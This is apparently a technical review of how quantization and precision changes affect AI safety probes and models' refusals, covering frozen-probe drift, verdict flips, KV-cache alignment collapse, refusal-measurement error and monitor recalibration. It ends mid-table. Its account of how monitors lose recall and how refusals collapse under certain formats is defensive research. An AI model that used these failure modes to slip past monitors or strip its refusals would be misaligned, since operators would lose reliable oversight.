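Another option is to train a new probe on the quantized model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trains probes on 4-bit models to detect false answers, and reports peak AUROCs of 0.998 on HaluEval-QA, a question-answering benchmark, and 1.000 on a synthetic benchmark. This shows that the information is still readable after quantization, but not that a probe trained on the full-precision model would find it. The paper includes no full-precision comparison.

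### What AUROC leaves out

Duan recorded recall at a 1% false-positive rate as well as AUROC, but reports recall only by monitor, pooled across all 12 updates. Two-thirds of the pooled results come from fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about the effect of quantization.

The pooled figures show that a small drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in recall. For the high-stakes monitor, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, while median recall at 1% false positives fell by 12 percentage points. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two prompts.

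Separate recall figures for quantized models would still not test the threshold chosen before quantization. Researchers normally compute recall after resetting the threshold so that 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm. If quantization adds the same amount to every score, the new threshold shifts by that amount too, and neither recall nor AUROC changes.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) shows, using artificial data, that a uniform shift can leave AUROC unchanged while accuracy at the original threshold falls from 73.5% to 55%, close to guessing. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy after a large shift, but only 17% to 37% when Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise. Shifts are plausible in practice because quantization schemes with an offset can add a constant error to individual activations, but artificial data can't show how often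 this happens.

### Does the direction itself move?

Varshney also measured whether quantization rotates the direction that a probe relies on. To get a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Varshney averaged the activations of 89 harmful prompts and subtracted the average for 89 harmless ones. Varshney repeated this on simulated 8-bit and 4-bit copies and compared each direction with the original by their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical. The cosine was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits, an angle of about 15 degrees.

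Two estimates of the same direction also differ if they come from different prompts, so a cosine below 1 is not enough to prove a rotation. If a researcher splits the prompts in half and estimates the direction from each half, the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ² / N

where n is the number of prompts in each group, N is the number of entries in an activation vector, and ρ is the distance between the group averages divided by the typical spread of a single entry. Here n = 89, N = 1,536 and ρ is about 61, so κ is about 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982. Random halves within the 4-bit model agreed almost as well, at 0.980. The measured 0.965 is clearly lower, so the direction did rotate at 4 bits. At 8 bits, Varshney detected no movement.

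A rotation of this size should only slightly reduce a frozen probe's ability to rank harmful inputs above harmless ones. The gap between the average harmful and harmless activations along the old direction is still 96.5% of the gap along the new one. This may be why AUROC barely falls at 4 bits. But Varshney also found that the activations' component along the original direction was about 7% smaller on average in the 4-bit model. With a fixed threshold, this shrinkage could make the probe miss harmful cases.

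*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) reports a similarly small change in Llama-3.1-8B. Its tool measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in a model's activations, in units of their spread. The separation fell 4.4%, from 5.67 in fp16 to 5.42 at 4 bits, which was the largest drift among the three safety concepts tested.

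That measurement uses only 16 pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the fp16 value is 4.03 to 10.30. Using the same pairs for both formats removes some of this uncertainty, but Messenger gives no interval for the difference. The tool is designed to scan whole models for tampering, so the measurement doesn't test a frozen probe. The separation also can't show that a model is safe, because one altered model in the study had a separation of 5.45 and complied with nearly every harmful request.

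### Losses at a single layer

Bakker and Louizos designed probes that can move from one language model to another. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new input by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Their preferred version joins the activations from many layers before computing the angles.

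To test quantization, they trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts and froze them:

| Model and format | Change in AUROC, ordinary probe | Change in AUROC, anchored probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | −0.003 | −0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NF4 | −0.002 | +0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NF4 | −0.036 | −0.003 |

The results for the larger model agree with Duan's. The smaller model lost about ten times as much, mostly at one of the six layers tested. The figures for ordinary probes are averages over those layers, so if a single layer accounted for the entire NF4 loss, a probe there would have lost about 0.22. An operator with a probe at that layer would have had a serious problem that the average doesn't show. The model's small size alone doesn't explain the loss, because Duan rarely saw large drops in Gemma-2-2B, which is even smaller.

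The anchored probes probably resisted quantization because they combine layers. When Bakker and Louizos computed the angles from one layer at a time, the smaller model lost 0.023 at 8 bits and 0.026 in NF4, not much less than with ordinary probes. They didn't test an ordinary probe that reads all six layers, so the anchors may not be necessary for this benefit.

Combining layers also helped after fine-tuning. On the larger model, ordinary probes lost between 0.048 and 0.081, while anchored probes lost at most 0.012. Probes lose more performance when they are reused on a completely different language model. The AUROC of a probe that predicts whether a guard model will label a response unsafe fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset.

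### When only the format or batch changes

Khatri tested how changing the batch size and floating-point format affected 768 probes for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, but did not test quantized weights. The probes, some linear and others small neural networks, classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. They read activations at either the last token of the prompt or a generated token.

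At the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between runs, or about one in 1,300. By the 20th generated token, the rate had risen to 2.8%:

| What changed | Flips at the prompt | Flips at token 20 | Token 20, same text | Token 20, different text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Batch size, fp16 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 15.8% |
| Batch size, bf16 | 0.14% | 3.6% | 0.28% | 13.2% |
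| fp32 to fp16 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.03% | 13.3% |
| fp32 to bf16 | 0.12% | 4.4% | 0.24% | 12.9% |

Most of the flips during generation occurred because the model had written different text, which accounted for about 96% of the flips at token 20. Changing the batch size in bf16 altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and at token 20 the two runs had different tokens in 25%. Across all the comparisons, when the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts at token 20 changed. When the text matched, the rate stayed between 0.12% and 0.15% at every generated position tested.

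The same rounding noise affects a model's choice of words much more than a probe's classification. The model picks each token from more than 100,000 options, and the top two are often nearly tied, whereas the probe chooses between two classes and its score is usually well away from the threshold.

The probes in this experiment classified the prompt, so the correct answer never changed. If a safety probe classifies the response instead, its verdict may correctly change when the response does. Operators who need repeatable verdicts can use batch-invariant kernels, or run the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions before probing it.

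The flips went almost equally in both directions. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts changed one way and 6,813 the other. AUROC changed by at most 0.0005, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate by at most 0.34 percentage points. But Khatri warns that both tasks are easier than safety monitoring, where narrower margins should make flips more common.

Duan's main probes read only the prompt, so changes in the generated text did not affect them. Quantizing the weights usually disturbs a model more than changing its batch size does, so a probe on generated tokens would also read different text more often. In 12 of Duan's combinations, probes that read the response lost 0.082 in AUROC after an update, compared with 0.030 for those that read the prompt.

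### When fp16 overflows

The fp16 overflow in Gemma-3-4B was a much more serious failure than rounding noise. It left most of the activations Khatri recorded undefined, and it happened with every dataset and batch size. Developers who had reported the problem earlier traced it to the way Gemma scales its inputs, combined with unusually large weights after its normalisation steps.

Activations in the model's early layers were still valid on the prompt, so a probe there could have worked. During generation even those became meaningless, because the model was choosing tokens from undefined scores. Khatri had to discard every fp16 result for Gemma, which removed 96 of the 864 planned probes.

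An operator would probably notice that the model's text had become nonsense. But a system that checks prompts before generation could let a harmful request through before then, because an undefined score never exceeds a threshold. Running the model in bf16 avoids the overflow. The monitor can also treat any undefined score as a fault and refuse to continue.

### Weak signals and lower precision

Monitors that rely on weaker signals than these probes may suffer more from quantization. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, many of which people can interpret. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used a frozen sparse autoencoder to measure how closely each feature's values in a quantized Gemma-2-2B correlated with those in the original, and counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was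 above 0.9. At 8 bits, 99% of the features survived, compared with 51% at 6 bits and 12% at 4 bits.

These figures exaggerate the contrast with probes. The method used plain rounding with one scale per row of weights, and the 4-bit model was much worse at predicting text, so it was more damaged than a typical NF4 or GPTQ model. Stronger features still survived far more often. At 6 bits, 5% of the quarter of features with the lowest peak values survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. A developer who builds a monitor on a single weak feature therefore has more reason to worry than one who uses a probe for a broad concept such as harmfulness.

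The frozen-probe tests also go no lower than 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Coarser activations could affect probes directly. With 4-bit activations, many small values round to zero. This always shrinks them, so the errors may not cancel out across inputs.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that with AWQ and 4-bit activations, Qwen3-8B kept 86% of its performance on a test of induction (continuing a pattern from earlier in the text) but only 19% on a test of retrieval. These tests measure the model's own abilities, so it remains unknown how well a frozen safety probe would work in that format.

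The frozen-probe tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and researchers tested only linear probes on quantized models. Some of Kramár and colleagues' newer probe designs for Gemini pass each activation through a small network and then use the highest token scores instead of the average. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces independent errors about tenfold, whereas taking the maximum does not and favours tokens whose errors raise the score. In a long harmless prompt, rounding noise could therefore push the score towards a false alarm.

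## Does quantization weaken a model's own refusals?

Quantization can weaken a model's refusals, but often it barely changes them, and some quantized models refuse more than the original. Rounding the weights to 8 bits rarely has much effect. At 4 bits, the results range from almost no change to a fall of more than 60 percentage points in the refusal rate, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict the effect. Reducing the precision of the key-value cache by a single bit can remove nearly all of a model's refusals.

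### Losses that a quality check would miss

Developers often check whether a quantized model still writes well, and assume that if it does, it is still safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The table leaves out the six unquantized versions. Its last column counts versions whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while their text-quality score fell by no more than 2 points.

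| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate, by a model judge | Hidden losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 2.6 points | 0 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 1.8 points | 0 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 8.2 points | 1 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 points | 1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 points | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 points | 4 |

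In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals fell by between 12 and 68 points without a loss in text quality. The worst case was the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, where refusals fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. Its text-quality score rose by 8 points in both versions, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved them. Two other versions, both of a small Qwen model, lost text quality as well as refusals, which is easier to notice.

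Language models judged the answers. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 of them and agreed with the first on 89.9%, and none of the serious cases changed category. But the range of 12 to 68 points comes from a separate count of refusals, and the largest changes the first judge found were smaller, as the table shows. For the 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral 7B, the refusal rates from keyword matching and from the judge differed by 65 points, so the choice of measure can affect the result as much as the choice of format.

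The 4-bit rounding alone may not have caused the largest losses. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, converted the same Llama model to the 4-bit NF4 format. Its refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, changed by only 0.4 points. Rounding also would not normally improve a model's text, so something else, such as the prompt format or the software, may have differed between Kadadekar's versions.

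### Smaller and more mixed results

Relative percentages can make a drop in refusals look larger than it is. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, used GPTQ to quantize five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then gave them 450 harmful medical requests from MedSafetyBench. The largest relative drop at 4 bits was 28.3%, in the medical model Meditron-7B, which refused only about 46 requests before quantization and 33 after. Qwen2.5-7B had a smaller relative drop of 17.8% but lost more refusals, going from 168 to 138.

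Qwen2.5-7B refused less often at 4 bits but kept nearly all its accuracy on medical exam questions, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the drop in refusals. At 8 bits, Meditron-7B refused only one fewer request than it did before quantization. Twagirayezu and Mitra detected refusals by keyword, and they warn that this method probably missed some of Meditron's.

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) found little change in English. They tried five formats on three models of similar size. Apart from one failed combination, the share of harmful answers moved by at most 2.9 percentage points on one English test and 2.7 on another.

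GPTQ quantization reduced Llama-3.1-8B's safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. Its share of safe answers fell from 83% to 79% in English, from 15% to 7% in Korean and from 32% to 15% in Arabic. Safety training tends to be weaker outside English, so more of the refusals in Korean and Arabic may have been only slightly more likely than compliance before quantization.

The failed combination was Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant, a method that rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. The model produced only invalid or irrelevant text, which would not help a malicious user, but the automatic classifiers for both English tests scored 100% of its answers as harmful. Al Hakim and colleagues left this model out of their comparison, where its scores could have been mistaken for a total loss of safety.

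A similar problem affects part of *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026). At 4 bits, the judge counted the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as fulfilling 78% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse, up from 57% before quantization. But 42% of the 4-bit model's answers were repetitive, up from 3%. When a user asked for an insult, for example, the model kept repeating that it was not "insinuating" anyone. The judge may have counted some of these repetitive answers as compliance.

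The 4-billion-parameter version stayed coherent and followed explicit instructions almost as well as before. At 4 bits, it fulfilled 19.0% of the harmful requests, up from 14.7%, and agreed to 53.7% of requests to deceive someone, up from 42.7%. With AWQ, its rate of harmful answers fell to 11.0%. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization affects responses to morally ambiguous requests more than responses to clearly harmful ones, as one would expect if the model refuses the ambiguous requests by a smaller margin.

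### How much of the loss comes from the measurement?

A refusal detector can make mistakes without distorting a comparison, provided that it makes the same mistakes at every precision. Abbas and colleagues write the refusal rate that a detector reports as

measured rate = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

where r is the true refusal rate, s is the share of refusals that the detector catches, and c is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after quantization, and the detector never mistakes another answer for a refusal. If it catches 90% of refusals before quantization but only 80% afterwards, because the model now phrases them differently, the measured rate falls from 54% to 48%. The study would report a loss of 6 points that never happened.

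A common keyword list was poor at detecting refusals. It searched only the first 200 characters, so it missed refusals that came after a long preamble. It also missed refusals from one model family that wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe. On a sample chosen to include many such cases, it found a third of the refusals that human readers found.

Abbas and colleagues corrected the list and compared it with other measures on eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. One of these measures was WildGuard, a guard model that labels refusals and harmful answers separately. For another, the researchers adjusted the automatic counts using two people's labels for 100 answers.

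| Measure, averaged over the models | 16-bit | NF4 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, corrected keyword list | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusals, WildGuard | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusals, adjusted with human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful answers, adjusted with human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

Refusal weakened on every measure, but harmful answers account for only a little over half of the 4.7-point drop measured by the keyword list. About 1 point came from answers that neither refused nor caused harm, and the rest was detector error. The adjustment behind these estimates assumes that, among answers with the same automatic labels, people would judge the same share harmful at 4 bits as at 16. If that share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the rise in harmful answers would disappear, and 100 human labels are too few to rule this out.

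The averages also hide large differences between models. The refusal rate fell by 18.5 points in the largest SmolLM2 model, while four of the eight models showed no significant change. In one 8-bit format that rounds activations, whether a model refused a given prompt depended on how the prompts were batched. Shuffling the prompts changed 35 of 520 labels for one model, compared with 1 at 16 bits, though the overall refusal rate barely changed.

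A simpler objection is that refusals vary even without quantization. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran 876 harmful prompts through unquantized models 20 times each, using four temperatures (which control how randomly a model picks its words) and five random seeds. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of the prompts received more than one label. With a different judge, the figure was 27% for the same model and between 18% and 28% across four models.

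These percentages are not directly comparable with a fall in the refusal rate, because a single unusual answer in 20 makes a prompt count as unstable, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Most of the quantization studies also used a temperature of zero. At that setting, 5% to 12% of Larsen's prompts still changed verdict between seeds, partly because the judge labelled identical answers differently. One Qwen model wrote exactly the same answer five times for 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them.

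### Is quantization more than random noise?

Rounding changes every weight slightly, and perhaps any change of that size would disturb refusals in the same way. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each.

Two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. In a separate stress test of refusals, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The increase was 19 points when measured with human labels, with a wide range of uncertainty. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

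Kaya then built models with artificial errors as large as the real rounding errors. If rounding turns a weight of 0.137 into 0.143, the error is +0.006. Kaya reversed the sign of every error in one model, so this weight would become 0.131. Three other models had the real errors shuffled among neighbouring weights, and three more had random noise in place of the real errors.

The shuffled and random errors changed the refusal rate by several points in some cases, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real error moved the estimate in the opposite direction in both models, though neither reversal was significant on its own. Halving the error in the Llama model still reduced compliance by 5.8 points, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. So the shifts depended on the pattern of rounding errors, not just their size.

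This may be why studies of the same model disagree. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell 23 points with AWQ, while Kaya's AWQ version complied about as often as the original. The studies used different prompts and measures, and each AWQ conversion also produces its own rounding errors. The studies agree more closely about Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format. It changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's judged results, and Kaya detected no shift in either model.

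Kaya also found that 3% to 10% of the 8-bit versions' verdicts changed in the stress test, even though the rate of harmful answers moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. At 4 bits, about 18% of verdicts changed in two of the models.

These figures give a rough test of whether the smaller losses could be chance. If 18% of verdicts on 300 prompts change in random directions, the overall rate will typically move by about 2.4 points. The rise of 4.3 points that Agnihotri and colleagues found on SORRY-Bench is less than twice that, so it could be chance. Their rise of 11 points in deceptive answers is harder to dismiss. By the same reasoning, Meditron's loss of 13 refusals may be chance, but Qwen2.5-7B's loss of 30 probably isn't. Kadadekar's largest losses are far too big to come from random changes in verdicts.

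### Sudden collapse when the cache loses precision

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It measures the share of a model's original refusals that turn into compliance when only the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens, is quantized. At 4 bits, this share was 90% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 15% for Mistral-7B and under 1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

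Some of these collapses would be obvious to an operator from the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. Qwen's perplexity rose about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, but Mistral's rose by only 3% at 4 bits, so a standard quality check would have missed Mistral's loss of refusals. At 2 bits, one Yi model largely stopped distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones, complying with more than half of the unsafe requests it had previously refused and refusing 85% of safe ones.

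Refusals depend on the number format as well as the number of bits. In vLLM, Qwen lost 30% of its refusals when its cache used one 8-bit floating-point format. It lost 7% with another that has one more fraction bit, and 0.2% with simulated 8-bit integers.

Keyword matching can mislead here too. Abbas and colleagues describe another 2026 study in which cache compression reduced the number of refusals detected by keywords but not the number detected by a classifier. The collapse study used WildGuard instead of keywords, and WildGuard's labels agreed well with human readers' labels.

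The researchers explain the sudden decline using the refusal margin and the bell-curve formula for flips. Each bit of precision removed from the cache roughly doubles the noise σ. If a model's refusals all have narrow margins, almost none flip while the noise is small, but many flip together once it reaches the size of those margins. The researchers expect this in models that concentrate refusal in a small part of the network, and a gradual decline in models that spread it over many layers.

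Gemma's figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If all its refusals had the same margin, a flip rate of 0.8% at 3 bits would put that margin at 2.4σ. Going to 2 bits cuts the number of steps across the range from 7 to 3, so the noise should grow by a factor of 2.3 and the margin should shrink to about 1.0σ. The formula then predicts that 15% of refusals flip, far below the observed 92%.

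Noise centred on zero can never flip more than half of the refusals, so quantization errors at 2 bits must push the model consistently towards answering. Some of that push may come from noise raising the highest score among the many possible answering tokens, and some from general damage to the model.

### The refusal direction barely moves

Earlier research found that refusal in several chat models depends largely on a single direction in their activations. If quantization rotated this direction, the model might stop recognising requests that it should refuse. Kadadekar compared the direction before and after quantization and found a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version. The similarity was no lower in versions that had lost most of their refusals than in those that had lost few.

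The cosine measures only the angle between two directions. If a harmful prompt moves the activations 3 units along the refusal direction in the original model but 1 unit in the quantized one, the cosine could still be 1, even though the signal to refuse would be much weaker. Kaya measured this distance, and it didn't reliably predict behaviour either. Doubling the rounding error made the Llama model refuse even more, while its activations moved backwards along the refusal direction.

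Kadadekar also found that neurons that react differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was also true in conversions that did not harm refusals. The wording of the refusals was a more useful sign, because models that lost many refusals tended to replace their stock openings with more varied ones. A score based on four such features flagged all ten serious cases and cleared about half of the quantized versions, though Kadadekar had tuned it on those same versions.

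For the cache, the arrangement of the activations explains more. Suppose all the channels (the individual entries of the stored vectors) share a scale, the widest channel covers a range of 20, and a channel that matters for refusal covers a range of 2. With 3 bits there are 7 steps, each 2.86 wide, so the refusal channel's entire range fits inside one step. With its own scale, its steps would be 0.286 wide. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* expresses the benefit of separate scales as

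reduction in squared error = 1 − (average R² of the refusal channels) / (R² of the widest channel)

where R is a channel's range. In this example the reduction is 1 − 4/400, or 99%. If the refusal channel had a range of 18, it would be only 19%, because the shared scale already suited it fairly well.

### Protecting the weights that matter for safety

Al Hakim and colleagues tried to preserve refusals by leaving the most important weights unrounded. They scored each weight by estimating its effect on safety and fairness, then subtracting its importance for general text. They estimated each effect from the squared gradient of a suitable loss on 128 examples per property. They kept the 60% of weights with the highest scores at 16 bits and quantized the rest with AWQ. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that were safe in each of three languages.

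| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| AWQ with protected weights | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |

Protection alone can't explain why the repaired model is so much safer than the original, because leaving a weight unrounded can at best restore its original effect. The rounding errors in the remaining 40% of weights may have made the model more likely to refuse, as Kaya saw with a different Llama model. If so, another conversion might not have the same effect.

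Protecting this many weights also takes a lot of memory. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 gives an average of 11.2 bits per weight, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 11 gigabytes instead of 4. An FP8 version needs about 8, and in the same tests it stayed within 1.5 points of the original in all three languages. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. On one English test, that version gave harmful answers to 4.8% of requests, compared with 6.1% for the original, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

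Q-resafe, an earlier method, also identifies safety-critical weights, then retrains the quantized model to prefer safe answers. Al Hakim and colleagues compared its way of choosing weights with their own but left out the retraining, so their results don't measure its effect. With 20% of the weights protected, Q-resafe's choice led to fewer harmful answers on one test (3.4% vs. 4.8%) and more on another (9.3% vs. 6.7%), so neither choice is clearly safer.

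Other researchers repair the model during quantization. Q-realign restores its safety training this way, and another method adds a contrastive loss, which rewards the quantized model for resembling one set of examples and differing from another. Kadadekar mentions both methods but did not test them, and argues that developers should judge such repairs by direct safety tests instead of text quality.

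Giving smaller groups of weights their own scale is simpler but unreliable. When Kaya reduced the group size from 64 weights to 32, the rise in Qwen2.5-3B's harmful answers shrank only from 6.2 to 4.1 points.

### Repairing the cache

Repairs to the cache have used less memory in most of the models tested. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* describes a procedure that takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor and needs no retraining. The operator compresses one layer at a time to find where refusals are most fragile, then compares the flips at that layer under a shared scale with those under separate scales for each channel. If separate scales prevent most of the flips, the usual repair is to give every group of 64 channels its own scale. If they don't, the operator keeps the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.

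| Model and cache precision | Refusals lost | Refusals lost after repair | Repair | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 90.3% | 1.9% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | 91.8% | 2.7% | Scale for every 64 channels | About 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 51.6% | 7.6% | Scale for every 64 channels | About 3% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 15.2% | 7.3% | Scale for every 64 channels | About 3% |
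| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | 43.8% | 6.9% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% |

These repairs added less than 1% to the response time, but the wrong one can leave most of a model's refusals missing. Qwen was still missing 88% of its refusals with finer scales, and Gemma was still missing 79% with its first two layers kept at 16 bits.

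## How should a monitor be tested and adjusted after conversion?

After a conversion, an operator needs to know how many verdicts have changed and whether recall and false alarms are still acceptable. AUROC, accuracy and text quality can all stay the same while verdicts change, so the operator has to compare the two versions directly:

1. Run the exact build on the target hardware, with the same weights, engine, kernels and batch settings as in service. Many experiments only simulate quantization by rounding values and converting them back to floating point, which leaves out the target chip's own arithmetic.
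2. Give the original and converted versions the same inputs, and record every score as well as every verdict. The scores can reveal a shift, undefined values or a ceiling that no score exceeds. If the conversion affects the monitored model, compare verdicts on identical finished text first, then on newly generated text.
3. Restart each version and run it again with nothing else changed. This measures the noise floor, which batch-invariant kernels can lower.
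4. Measure recall and false positives at the old threshold, then recall at the false-positive rate that the operator can afford.
5. Reset the threshold on fresh harmless data, and check the result on data that played no part in setting it.
6. Repeat the test after every change of format, engine or chip.

A frozen probe may need realignment before step 5. A trained refusal has no threshold to reset, so the operator would have to repair the model or choose a different conversion.

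Subtracting the noise floor takes some care. Suppose 1.0% of verdicts differ between the original and the converted version, and 0.6% differ when the operator merely restarts either one. Plain subtraction leaves 0.4% for the conversion. But independent random errors partly cancel, so their standard deviations don't simply add up. If cases are spread evenly near the threshold, the flip rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the error, and the conversion alone would cause

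√(1.0² − 0.6²) = 0.8%

The result of plain subtraction is therefore best treated as a minimum.

### How many cases are enough?

Finding no flips in a test does not prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%, or roughly

p ≈ 3.7 / n

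If conversion flips no verdicts in 2,400 test cases, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. At that rate, a monitor making a million daily checks would flip 1,500 verdicts a day. If only 300 of the test cases are harmful, the flip rate for those cases could be as high as 1.2%.

False-positive rates need larger samples because false alarms are rare. To estimate a rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

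n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

harmless cases. For an accuracy of 20%, r is 0.2:

| False-positive rate | Harmless cases needed | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 91 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 96 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 96 |

The operator has to collect nearly 100 false alarms, whatever the rate. Both formulas assume independent cases, so 50 versions of the same prompt provide much less evidence than 50 different prompts.

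A change in recall is easier to measure, provided that both versions judge the same harmful cases. Of the thousand harmful cases in the earlier example of random noise, the converted monitor missed 42 that the original had caught and caught 33 that the original had missed. Recall fell by 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Testing each version on a different thousand cases would have given a margin of error of 3.8 points, and reducing that to 1.7 would have taken about five times as many cases.

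Counting flips requires no labels, so an operator can run both versions on a large sample of real traffic. People then need to label only the cases where the verdicts differ, because on the rest the two versions are either both right or both wrong. These labels show how many more harmful cases the converted monitor misses, but not how many both versions miss.

### Resetting the threshold

To aim for a 1% false-positive rate, an operator can score 9,999 harmless cases with the converted monitor and set the threshold at the 100th highest score. A new harmless case from the same source then has a 100 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. The actual rate for any one sample will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

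A small sample is not enough to set a threshold for a false-positive rate as low as 1%. Chen and Yu aimed for that rate and set their thresholds at the highest of 32 scores. A new harmless image has a 1 in 33 chance of scoring above all 32, so the average false-positive rate would be about 3%.

The harmless data should be separate from the sample data used for quantization. Methods such as GPTQ fit the network to that sample, so the monitor's scores on it may have moved less than its scores on real traffic.

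Setting the threshold by F1 is riskier. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors that reject images a classifier is likely to get wrong. They tried nine kinds of threat, such as blurred or unfamiliar images, and four ways of choosing the data for setting the threshold. In 116 of the 864 experiments, the threshold with the best F1 made the monitor reject every test image.

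Dang and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between the two kinds of case in the data. If a monitor should reject 80% of the cases, rejecting all of them gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89, which may be hard to beat. One remedy they tried was to balance the two groups. Another was to replace F1 with

√(recall × (1 − false-positive rate))

which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

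An operator can set the threshold by false-positive rate using only harmless data, without predicting which attacks will occur. But harmless data can't show whether the monitor still catches attacks, so the operator must measure recall again at the new threshold. If recall is lower than the original monitor's at the same false-positive rate, the operator needs a better conversion or must rely partly on the original model.

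### Choosing the bit width by the decision boundary

A developer usually picks the smallest bit width that keeps accuracy acceptable. Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, adds a limit on how far the decision boundary moves. The boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes have equal scores. If g is the gap between the two scores at an input, and G is how steeply the gap changes as the input changes, then approximately

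distance to the boundary = |g| / G

movement of the boundary = |change in g| / G

Suppose the gap is 2 and changes by 4 for each unit the input moves, so the boundary is 0.5 units away. If quantization reduces the gap to 1.5, the verdict stays the same, but the boundary moves 0.125 units closer, which is a quarter of the original distance.

Kiselev's rule limits the typical movement relative to the typical distance, how much the boundary may rotate, and how much it may differ on two-dimensional slices through the input space. The developer chooses the smallest bit width that meets these limits and the usual limits on accuracy and flips.

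| Test set | Bits chosen by accuracy | Flips | Bits chosen by boundary | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
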